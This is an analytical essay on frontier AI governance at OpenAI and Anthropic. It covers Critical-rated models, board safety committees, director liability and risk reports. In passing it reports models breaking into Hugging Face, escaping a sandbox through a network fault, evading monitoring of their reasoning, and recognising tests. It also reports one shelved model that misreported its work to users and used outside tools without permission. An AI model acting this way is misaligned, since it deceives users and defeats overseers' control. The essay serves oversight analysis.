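The advisory group depends on other staff for its evidence, and in the summer of 2026 OpenAI reorganised some of them. The *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain those risks, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*. An OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

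Neither Constantin nor OpenAI disputes that senior staff in existing teams have taken responsibility for particular subjects. They disagree about whether what remains is still a team. Constantin originally concluded that no single team now had the whole picture. She later added OpenAI's denial and admitted that she should have asked the company for comment before publication.

Both arrangements have advantages. Specialists who work beside the researchers may spot a new ability sooner. A central team can more easily notice that the biology and hacking tests share a weakness, or that the standards for one subject have fallen below those for another. Without a central team, more of that comparison falls to Jain and the advisory group, whose members may have only a short time to review each report.

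OpenAI was also losing experienced staff. ETV Bharat reported that safety leader Johannes Heidecke, ethics chief Chloe Bakalar and chief futurist Joshua Achiam had recently left. The spokesperson did not mention the advisory group in the statement that both outlets quoted, so it is unclear whether the reorganisation changed the group's membership or who writes its reports.

### Astra reaches the Critical threshold

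Astra was the first real test of OpenAI's rules for Critical models. OpenAI determined on 7 August that the model might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity and confirmed it on 1 September. By 4 September it had released the model as GPT-6 Astra, its first with a Critical rating, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

In this situation, Version 2 requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The document describes in detail what a High model needs but contains no Critical standard. In April 2025 the company did not have a Critical model and expected to update the framework before it had one, but it already had Astra when it announced the rewrite on 18 August 2026.

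OpenAI stopped only some of its work on Astra. The company reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that some of the model's training and testing already met its new security requirements, while a significant number of other tasks remained on hold. It had also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

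The text of the rule narrowly supports the view that OpenAI complied. A lawyer for the company could argue that the duty to halt had not yet arisen in August, when Astra only *might* have been Critical. By the time OpenAI confirmed the rating, it had described stricter measures for isolating and monitoring models, and could say that these were the missing standard. A critic could reply that a company should not write the standard while preparing to release the model that has to meet it. The support is narrow because somebody still had to judge that the new measures were strong enough for a Critical model, with no published standard to judge them by.

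Some of the new measures leave less to judgement. If OpenAI's monitors flag a probable breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, and it is easy to check afterwards whether the deadline was met. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. Previously, it did not monitor every training run in which models used tools. In remarks reported by Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the model that broke into Hugging Face had no such monitoring because the company had underestimated it.

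Little is public about the advisory group's role in this. Under version 2, it should have decided whether Astra had crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards were sufficient. In the August announcement, OpenAI wrote that "we" had made the determination and did not mention the group. OpenAI did seek outside views. Help Net Security reported that the company would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate Astra's hacking abilities before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also includes evaluations of the model's alignment by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception.

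OpenAI soon used the Critical rating again. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, and rated both Critical for cybersecurity. GPT-6.2 Astra was also OpenAI's first public model to reach High for AI self-improvement. According to thezvi's account of the system card, it was better than its predecessor at evading some of the monitoring of its written reasoning. OpenAI said that it had applied its strongest safeguards so far, but this only compares them with its earlier ones. The test under version 2 is whether the safeguards were sufficient, which a reader can't judge without knowing how much risk remained.

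### GPT-6.1 Astra stays on the shelf

Between those two releases, on 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The announcement came a day before its annual developers' conference. In a *Wall Street Journal* interview quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Jain said the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two respects. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, at times using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

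Neither fault falls under the three areas in the table. Under version 2, the group would consider deception in the Safeguards Report, mainly as evidence against a claim that the safeguards would contain a misaligned model. OpenAI may have done this, or it may have applied a separate standard for products. Jain's comment that the company has "an extremely high bar" for what it ships to users, quoted in Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, is consistent with either explanation. Sam Altman, the chief executive, treated the decision as a normal business decision, because the model would not have been good for users.

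The decision counts in favour of OpenAI's arrangements, because the company held back a new model just before a conference at which it would have liked to show one, even though its chief executive has the last word. But this was a fairly easy case. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, two other GPT-6 models had come out the week before, and the company could train the same underlying model further and try again. Customers also dislike an assistant that lies about its work, so OpenAI had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to hold the model back. A harder test would be a model that customers loved but the advisory group considered too dangerous, and OpenAI has not reported facing one.

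Jain explained the decision in public and Altman defended it. Neither the interview nor the statement, as these outlets quote them, shows whether the advisory group recommended holding the model back, agreed afterwards or was not involved.

### Safety cases, with a veto for each reviewer

OpenAI published guidelines on safety cases on the day the news about GPT-6.1 Astra came out. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to safety-critical industries, where they support a decision to deploy a system. OpenAI wants to use them earlier, during training, and now believes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each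 new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody has seen before.

OpenAI's proposed safety guidelines for frontier AI training would give reviewers more power than its Safety Advisory Group has. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, several senior managers should examine the safety case, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them should be able to veto the training run. The managers responsible for the run should also be held accountable for the safety case and for any accident, including in their performance reviews.

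Under these guidelines, one worried executive could stop a training run, whereas under version 2 leadership could go ahead with a release that the whole advisory group considered too dangerous. The reason may be that a training run costs less to postpone than a release and is less visible to customers. After July, OpenAI also had good reason to regard training as dangerous, since its models had done their damage before any release.

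Giving each reviewer a veto makes it harder to outvote a cautious specialist, but it doesn't make the reviewers independent. They are all still employees, and one of them could be the research manager responsible for the run. Pachocki, as chief scientist, would also have a veto, and by his own account the company misjudged the model that escaped. A veto helps when one reviewer sees a danger that others have missed or played down, but not when all of them share the same mistaken estimate of what a model can do.

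Some of the other recommendations would be easier to audit because reviewers could check them from records. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists tamper-proof records of what models do in training, fixed limits on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested before work has to stop, and an automatic pause of the run if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. However, the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so they give nobody a veto over the release of a finished model. OpenAI had begun implementing the guidelines when it published them, and expected to revise them.

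### A review before every stage

Version 2 concentrates on releases and covers models for internal use mainly when they are agents that can carry out long tasks by themselves and represent a substantial advance. The stage reviews that OpenAI described in November close part of this gap. The move to internal use deserves its own review. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* explains that once employees start working with a model, it can reach more of the internet, the company's Slack messages and its code. OpenAI then relies less on sealing the model off and more on monitoring and the model's good behaviour.

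The same article explains why sealing a model off is not enough during research either. On 20 September a model in training used a fault in the network's configuration to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI halted the training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days. A stage review that looked only at the model could not have caught this, because the fault was in the network around it. OpenAI therefore evaluates both the model and its safeguards at each stage, and asks whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can reach. Like "sufficiently minimize", this is a substantive judgement. An auditor could confirm that a review took place before each move, but would learn little from that about whether the reviewers were right.

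OpenAI's description of who makes the judgement is surprisingly vague. The company wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by a committee of directors. Under version 2 of the framework, the group must assess every release the framework covers. The new wording could reflect the many stage reviews that fall outside the framework, such as one for a minor model going to a few employees. It could also mean that the safety organisation now settles more cases by itself and consults the group when it chooses to. The records that would show which is true are inside the company, and the directors have the right to ask for them.

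## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee: directors who can delay a release

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, decides whether to release a model, but a committee of directors can hold it back. This power first belonged to the whole board. It dates from December 2023, when OpenAI disclosed guidelines that let the board block a release even if Altman and his leadership team had approved it (Firstpost, *Who's the boss?*, 2023).

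### From Altman's committee to Kolter's

In May 2024 the board formed a Safety and Security Committee to advise it. OpenAI (2024) named four directors to the committee: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive. Five senior employees also joined, among them the chief scientist and the heads of security and preparedness. The members knew the technical work well, but six of the nine worked for the company, including Altman, whose decisions the committee would be reviewing. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board.

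In September 2024, after a 90-day review of its safety processes, OpenAI turned this body into an independent oversight committee. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) listed four members: Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning, as chair, with D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general. Altman and the employees were no longer members. This made the committee more independent, but it also lost most of its technical knowledge, because Kolter was now its only machine-learning researcher.

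In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and has since worked on evaluating frontier models for the US government. OpenAI's *Our structure* still listed all the members of the 2024 committee as directors in June 2026, so the committee probably now has five members.

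### What each member can judge

| Member | Background | Well placed to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter (chair) | Heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University | Whether a test was sound and a filter will hold |
| Paul Christiano | Alignment researcher and government adviser | Whether a model is misaligned or hiding its abilities |
| Paul Nakasone | Led US Cyber Command | How attackers would use a model, and how well OpenAI protects its own systems |
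| Adam D'Angelo | Co-founder and chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site | Whether safeguards will work in a product with many users |
| Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel of Sony | Legal duties, and gaps between a conclusion and the evidence for it |

When OpenAI (2024) appointed Kolter, it noted that his research includes automated ways to test how well models resist attack. OpenAI (2024) chose Nakasone for his knowledge of cybersecurity. D'Angelo was one of the four directors who dismissed Altman in 2023.

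None of the committee's five members is a biologist, although biology is one of the three areas that OpenAI's framework covers. The committee therefore has to rely on staff or outside experts to judge whether a model could help somebody make a pathogen. The Foundation's full board includes an oncologist, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, but oncologists are not necessarily experts on biological weapons.

For two years the committee also depended heavily on its chair for machine learning expertise. Suppose the chair of such a committee had told colleagues that the four filter failures in the invented release file were a good result. The others could have questioned the reasoning, but none of them could have said that the chair was technically wrong. A unanimous vote of four would then have included only one independent technical opinion. A second expert helps a good deal, because when the two disagree,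 the lay members at least learn that the question is open and can ask each expert to answer the other. But Kolter and Christiano come from the same field and may share some of its blind spots.

Expertise does not settle how much risk is acceptable either. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He also wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. A colleague who thought the risk far smaller could agree with him about the test results in a release file and still reach the opposite decision.

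Several members have other interests in the industry. Kolter co-founded Gray Swan AI, a security company, and is its chief technical adviser, according to Datadog's conference biography, *Zico Kolter*. This keeps him close to the technical work, but companies that build AI models are natural customers for such a firm. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman also sit on the board of the company they oversee.

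### Briefings, delays and the full board

Under the 2024 arrangements, OpenAI's leadership briefs the committee on the safety evaluations for each major release. The committee also meets staff from the safety and security teams and receives regular technical reports, including some on how models behave after release. Together with the full board, it can delay a launch until OpenAI has dealt with its concerns. For o1, a model released that year, the committee went beyond a completeness check by reviewing the criteria OpenAI had used to decide whether the model was fit to launch, as well as the test results.

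Leadership prepares the committee's briefings, which is a weakness. If it leaves out an awkward result, the committee's best chance of hearing about it is from staff, who may be reluctant to speak. In October 2026, a week after OpenAI fired them, the safety researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the committee in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They said the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI accused the three of breaking its policies on sensitive information, and that they dispute this. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, the committee has reason to worry if staff have become more cautious, because it relies on their candour.

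In June 2026 the Foundation's full board, which can reverse leadership's decision on a release, had eight members, including Altman, the chief executive. All of them except Kolter also sat on the company's board. A dispute between the committee and Altman could therefore end up before a board he sits on.

The committee's role in writing the rules is also less clear than it was. In 2024 OpenAI planned a single safety framework that the committee would approve. Under the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, which OpenAI wrote to meet its legal obligations, the company's lawyers manage updates and present material changes to the committee "for oversight". The committee may still approve these changes in practice, but the text does not require its approval.

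### The attorneys general's conditions

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated mission. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object, because they supervise charities in their states and the change could have affected the nonprofit's control over the business. Both set conditions. OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum of understanding on 27 October, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists Delaware's terms, which are largely the same.

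The committee stays with the nonprofit. It can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if the model is within the thresholds in OpenAI's framework. Its members can therefore make a substantive judgement that the framework has missed something, rather than having to approve any model that meets it. California's memorandum also requires a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, which is close to a veto.

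On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests. The same rule covers the committee's members when they do committee work, so those who sit on both boards may not weigh the revenue from a launch against its risks.

The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company, but can attend all of the company's board and committee meetings and must receive the safety information that its directors get. Within a year, at least one other director also had to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano became a director of the Foundation and a non-voting observer at the company in September 2026, which appears to have met that condition a few weeks before the deadline.

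The attorneys general's conditions protect the committee's power and its members' freedom from financial considerations, but leave the quality of the review to the members. Neither attorney general specified how closely the committee must examine a model, what expertise its members need or how often it must meet. California can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to examine major corporate changes such as a sale of control, and nobody has to send the state a release file. The nonprofit must notify California before materially changing the committee's authority, but does not need the state's consent.

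Campaigners disagreed about how much they had won. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal, but still contrary to its charitable mission. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that OpenAI did not answer a request for details of how it would keep the Foundation independent. Not For Private Gain reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had not published the contract containing the approval right or explained what it counts as a "safety and security" matter. A company could keep some decisions away from the committee by reading that term narrowly,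 as the disputes over GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed with other rules.

### Whether the committee has stopped a release

In November 2025 Kolter would not say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*). He said the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met".

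Six months later he answered under oath, as a witness in Elon Musk's lawsuit. Besides the two formal requests for delay, he described "many other times" when the committee had held up a model by asking for more data before its final review. He also said the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority.

This is good evidence that the committee does more than receive briefings, and it weakens Weissman's objection. The informal delays may be the more revealing part, because a member can ask for another test without having to show that the model is dangerous, and management can hardly call the question unreasonable. But Kolter did not say which models were delayed, for how long, or what changed as a result. A week's wait for a missing table and a month's wait for a stronger filter would both fit his description. The approval right also hasn't been tested publicly, since by his account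 management never refused. OpenAI's managers explained the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra themselves, so that case adds little to what is known about the committee.

Christiano has written that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee is hard to judge by that standard, because outsiders learned of its two formal delays only through a lawsuit about something else.

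### How Delaware courts examine directors' decisions

The Foundation and the company are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law governs their directors' duties. Under its business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the corporation. A claimant can rebut this, for instance by showing that most of the directors had a personal stake in the decision. Otherwise the court will not consider whether the decision was good. In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), a case about a Disney executive's severance payment, the Delaware Supreme Court described the duty of care in making decisions as "process due care only".

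*Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) is the classic example of a bad board process. The directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, agreed to sell it at a two-hour meeting, after a 20-minute talk by the chief executive and without reading the merger agreement. The court found them grossly negligent because they had not informed themselves, even though the sale price was well above the market price. Delaware's legislature responded by letting corporations shield their directors from damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith.

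Section 141(e) of the state's corporation law also fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the corporation's records and on reports from its officers, employees or board committees. They can also rely on outside experts if the corporation chose the expert with reasonable care and they reasonably believe the subject is within the expert's competence. This matters a great deal to a committee with lay members, because it means a retired general can accept a staff report on biology without checking the science.

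But a director who has reason to think a report unreliable cannot rely on it in good faith. The directors who had stopped believing Altman by November 2023 could hardly have claimed protection for approving a release on his word alone. A director's expertise can also weaken the defence. In a 2004 case about the buyout of Emerging Communications, a telephone company, the Delaware Court of Chancery held a director with specialist financial knowledge liable for supporting an unfairly low price, even though the board's financial adviser had called the price fair. On similar reasoning, Kolter or Christiano might find it harder than their colleagues to defend relying on a plainly weak test.

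### The duty to monitor

Directors can also be liable for failing to notice what is happening in their company. The duty to monitor comes from *In re Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company prosecuted over payments to doctors. A claimant must show either that the directors made no good-faith effort to set up a system for bringing problems to their attention, or that they had a system and consciously ignored problems reported through it. Either failure counts as bad faith, so the protection from damages does not apply. These claims are hard to prove, and courts dismiss most of them early.

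Since 2019, courts have let several claims about safety proceed. *Marchand v. Barnhill* concerned Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The company had safety manuals and government inspections, and its managers dealt with food safety. But the claim alleged that the board had no food-safety committee, did not regularly discuss the subject, and never received the warnings that reached managers. The Delaware Supreme Court let the claim proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

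In 2021, after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people, a court allowed a claim against Boeing's directors to proceed on similar grounds. The claim alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that the directors had treated the first crash mainly as a publicity problem. The directors of Clovis Oncology, a drug developer, included experts and received regular reports on the company's main drug trial. The claim against them survived because they had allegedly ignored signs that managers were inflating the results. None of these rulings found the directors liable, because at that stage a court assumes the allegations are true. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million.

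OpenAI is in a better position than Blue Bell was, because it has a safety committee that receives briefings. But it is not public whether anybody told the committee about the warning signs before the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Not For Private Gain reports that on 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to one of the company's tests but advised that they did not need to stop it. On 4 July the models crashed an internal server, and three days later the company resumed its hacking tests. If nobody told the committee, the resemblance to Blue Bell would be uncomfortable, although a single failure of reporting is usually not enough for liability. The briefings that OpenAI described in 2024 centre on major releases, so they may not have covered models still in testing.

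Courts have also applied the duty mainly to breaches of the law, and have been reluctant to punish directors for misjudging a business risk. Releasing a dangerous model may not be illegal. California's Senate Bill 53 partly closes this gap by allowing penalties for a developer that breaks its own published framework. This gives directors a legal reason to monitor compliance.

### How far these rules reach a nonprofit's directors

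The rules on decisions and on reliance also apply fairly directly to the Foundation. Section 141 covers nonprofit corporations too, unless their charters provide otherwise. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), a dispute over a charitable foundation, the Delaware Supreme Court held that judges should not second-guess a charity's directors any more than they would a business's directors. It added that a charity's directors have a special duty to advance the charity's goals.

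The duty to monitor applies less clearly to the Foundation's directors, because the leading cases all concern businesses. But it is part of the duty of loyalty, which they owe under both Delaware law and California's memorandum. The memorandum also requires them to further the mission, and directors who consciously ignored safety could hardly claim to be doing that.

The larger difference is who can sue. Stockholders bring most of these claims against businesses, but the Foundation has none. In Delaware the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. A state official with many other responsibilities is unlikely to go to court over one doubtful release, though officials do sometimes sue. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents, alleging a culture that puts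 growth and speed ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Stockholders could still sue the company's directors, who include D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. Kolter and Christiano are only observers on that board, so the two committee members best able to find a technical mistake are probably the least exposed to such a lawsuit.

### Do the rules favour process over safety?

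Arguably, a director who worries mainly about liability will want regular briefings, reports from qualified staff and minutes that record a discussion, but has little reason to test the reports' conclusions. Asking hard questions could even increase the director's legal risk, since a director who discovers a warning and does nothing is in a worse position than one who never saw it.

Expert testimony in Musk's lawsuit supports the same conclusion. David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's side called as an expert on nonprofits, testified on the assumption that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it needed none. According to Piedmont Exedra, he said that a board could not accept such conduct. He could reach that judgement without knowing how dangerous the model was.

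The Blue Bell ruling partly answers the argument. The company's paperwork was in fair order, but the court let the claim proceed because the directors had allegedly not paid attention themselves. A committee that confirmed only that OpenAI had run its tests and filed its reports would be taking a similar risk. But honest attention would satisfy a court. Suppose the committee spends a day on the invented release file, asks about the four filter failures and accepts an explanation that turns out to be wrong. If the model then causes a disaster, the directors will almost certainly not be liable. The law gives directors reason to go beyond a completeness check and some way towards a reasonableness review, but it does not require a fresh assessment.

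The law gives the committee's members little reason to hesitate if they want to rerun a test or pay a virologist to challenge the staff's findings. The business judgment rule protects a decision to delay as much as a decision to release, even if the delay is expensive and proves unnecessary. Stockholders would also struggle to complain that a delay had cost them money, because the directors may consider only the mission.

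The committee may not have enough people to oversee the company. All its members are part-time, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to this oversight. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". But California's memorandum requires the company to supply, free of charge, the staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

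## Anthropic: risk reports, trustees and outside reviewers

Staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set out the case for the models' safety in long reports, whereas OpenAI's directors review releases mainly through private briefings from management. Anthropic publishes its reports with some redactions, and a body of trustees can ask for outside experts to examine them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, contains these rules. The policy is voluntary, and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework covers the company's legal obligations.

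### From fixed thresholds to written arguments

The first version of the policy, from September 2023, relied on if-then commitments, which required Anthropic to put matching safeguards in place if a model reached a capability threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

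Under version 2, in October 2024, Anthropic had already dropped the prespecified tests for those thresholds and asked staff to make a case that a model was far enough from each one. It explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. By February 2026, it could rule out the threshold for automating AI research only with "assessments that are more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026).

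Version 3 came out two weeks later. In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the biology tests that were quick and easy to run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available before such studies finish.

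Anthropic's other reasons concerned the limits of what one company can do. It said that governments had moved slowly and that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible without their help. For example, RAND, a research institute, had found that security against the most capable hacking organisations was not currently possible. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

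Version 3 therefore keeps capability thresholds but attaches two lists to them. The first sets out what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do. The second contains recommendations for the whole industry. Most of these describe an argument that a developer should be able to make, for instance that small groups of users will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not commit to meeting the recommendations unilaterally. It will delay a highly capable model to meet them if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will also delay if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own fall short. Neither commitment applies in a close race against a careless competitor, when the temptation to cut corners would probably be greatest.

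### What a Risk Report must argue

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers all the company's public models, and any models in internal use that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. For each danger, staff present evidence of what the models can do and how they behave, describe the safeguards, and estimate the remaining risk. They must then assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. They must also review changes to the safeguards since the last report, and whether decisions to start using new models internally still seem reasonable.

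In Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), for example, the part on misaligned models rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Staff support the claim about misalignment with four narrower ones, including one based on experience with earlier models and another based on Anthropic's checks of the current models' behaviour. Some of the narrower claims reach only "somewhat unlikely", so the case depends on combining several imperfect pieces of evidence. It would be weaker than it looks if they shared a flaw, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes, which the company lists among the limitations.

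Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with every release. If it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than any it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks. The policy's rules on approval and outside review apply to Risk Reports but do not expressly extend to these separate analyses, and a release between reports depends mainly on one official.

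### Who approves it

| Who | What they do | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| Staff specialists | Assess the risks and draft the report | Substantive |
| Other staff | Look for gaps and weak methods | Substantive |
| Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive | Decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether plans go ahead | Substantive, and whether the risk is acceptable |
| Board of directors | Receives the report and the decision, and must approve the report in one case | Mainly whether the risk is acceptable |
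| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Does the same, and can request an outside review | Mainly whether the risk is acceptable |
| Outside reviewers | Publish an opinion on the report | Substantive |
| Compliance reviewers | Check about once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures | Procedural |

The Responsible Scaling Officer is a member of staff who carries out the policy. The officer approves development and deployment decisions, checks major contracts against the policy and makes judgement calls about what it means. The officer and the chief executive propose changes to it together. One employee can therefore help write a rule, interpret it and apply it, which is a lot of power. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and if a report concerns the officer, at least one director must receive it.

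The officer and the chief executive make the final decision on an ordinary Risk Report. The policy has no rule for a disagreement between them, though its wording suggests that both must agree. The two then "promptly" send the report, their decision and the internal criticism to the board and the Trust. At least 200 employees also receive the full text and can notice if the public version leaves out something important.

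Anthropic's annual compliance review is the clearest example of a procedural check at any of the laboratories. The company hires an outside party to do it, and the policy limits the review's focus to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer might confirm, for instance, that the board received a report on time.

### When competitors' risks are part of the case

Anthropic has to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models. It can still argue that the model is acceptable because it adds so little. If such an argument plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the officer and the chief executive can't approve the report alone. The board and the Trust must both explicitly approve it.

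Suppose the head of safety in the invented release file admitted the filter was too weak, but argued that attackers could already get the same help from a competitor's model. Judging whether the competitor's model is as dangerous takes technical knowledge, but a trustee with no training in machine learning can judge as well as an engineer whether a company should add to a danger because others already have. The report also has to explain what Anthropic knows about its competitors, what benefits it expects from going ahead, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

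It makes sense to require more signatures here, because otherwise each company could use the others as an excuse. But the policy does not define "a major role", and the people who draft a report decide how heavily it relies on competitors. If they describe the risk as low in absolute terms, they do not need the extra approval. The board and the Trust would still see the report and could object, but only after the officer and the chief executive had decided.

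### How the trustees can call in experts

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of trustees whose main power is over Anthropic's board. Under the structure Anthropic proposed for its stock-market listing, the Trust would elect a majority of the directors, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Most of its trustees are not machine-learning specialists. The blogger Mowshowitz, who publishes as thezvi, thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

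Version 3.2 of the policy, from April 2026, partly makes up for this. It lets the Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report, or of any section, and choose whether the review is public or private. The Trust must also approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, and Anthropic must brief the trustees regularly on its tests, safeguards and training.

A trustee who cannot tell whether a laboratory study was large enough therefore needs only to notice that a biology section's conclusion depends on it and ask for a biologist's opinion. OpenAI's safety committee has two machine-learning experts and no biologist, but the Trust can consult a different specialist on each subject. The trustees can also judge parts of a reviewer's suitability without technical training, such as whether the reviewer has invested in Anthropic.

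But trustees have to recognise when they need help, and a well-written report may give them no reason to ask. Anthropic proposes the reviewers, so the Trust can reject a name but can't simply appoint its own. If the reviewer and the company's staff disagree, the trustees still have to decide whom to believe, which is some of the difficulty they wanted to avoid. Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested a review of the August report when it came out, and would "at minimum" have requested one for the next report.

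The board could also remove the Trust's right to request a review, because it must consult the trustees before changing the policy but does not need their consent. Directors would presumably hesitate to offend the body that elects most of them. However, Observer reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and six other founders would control 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust.

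### Who can review a report, and on what terms

Outside review is compulsory only if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has significantly redacted the public version. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. A report is "significantly redacted" if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with it. This is sensible because other researchers can check a report they can read in full. The Trust can decide by itself that a report is significantly redacted, but Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable.

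Reviewers need significant experience in testing for dangerous abilities and behaviour, including an understanding of how such tests can mislead. They should also have reasons to be candid, so a firm whose income depends entirely on Anthropic and similar companies is unsuitable. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their managers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their managers also cannot be related to, romantically involved with or living with anyone at Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists expertise and independence among its requirements for evaluators, including the METR staff who now have employee-like access to the company.

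At least one reviewer sees each section, and Anthropic can withhold text from them only for legal reasons. Reviewers assess whether the report contains enough information and whether its reasoning is sound, and they say where they disagree. They also give an opinion on whether the public version's redactions are justified. They must keep confidential information secret but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them.

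The policy guarantees reviewers the report, but not the models or the underlying data, and Anthropic expects to spend only "some time" answering their questions. This is enough for a reasonableness review, but not for a fresh assessment. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days of that. The officer and the chief executive have usually decided by then, which limits what a review can achieve. Anthropic hopes to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may later require this.

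### METR's review of the February report

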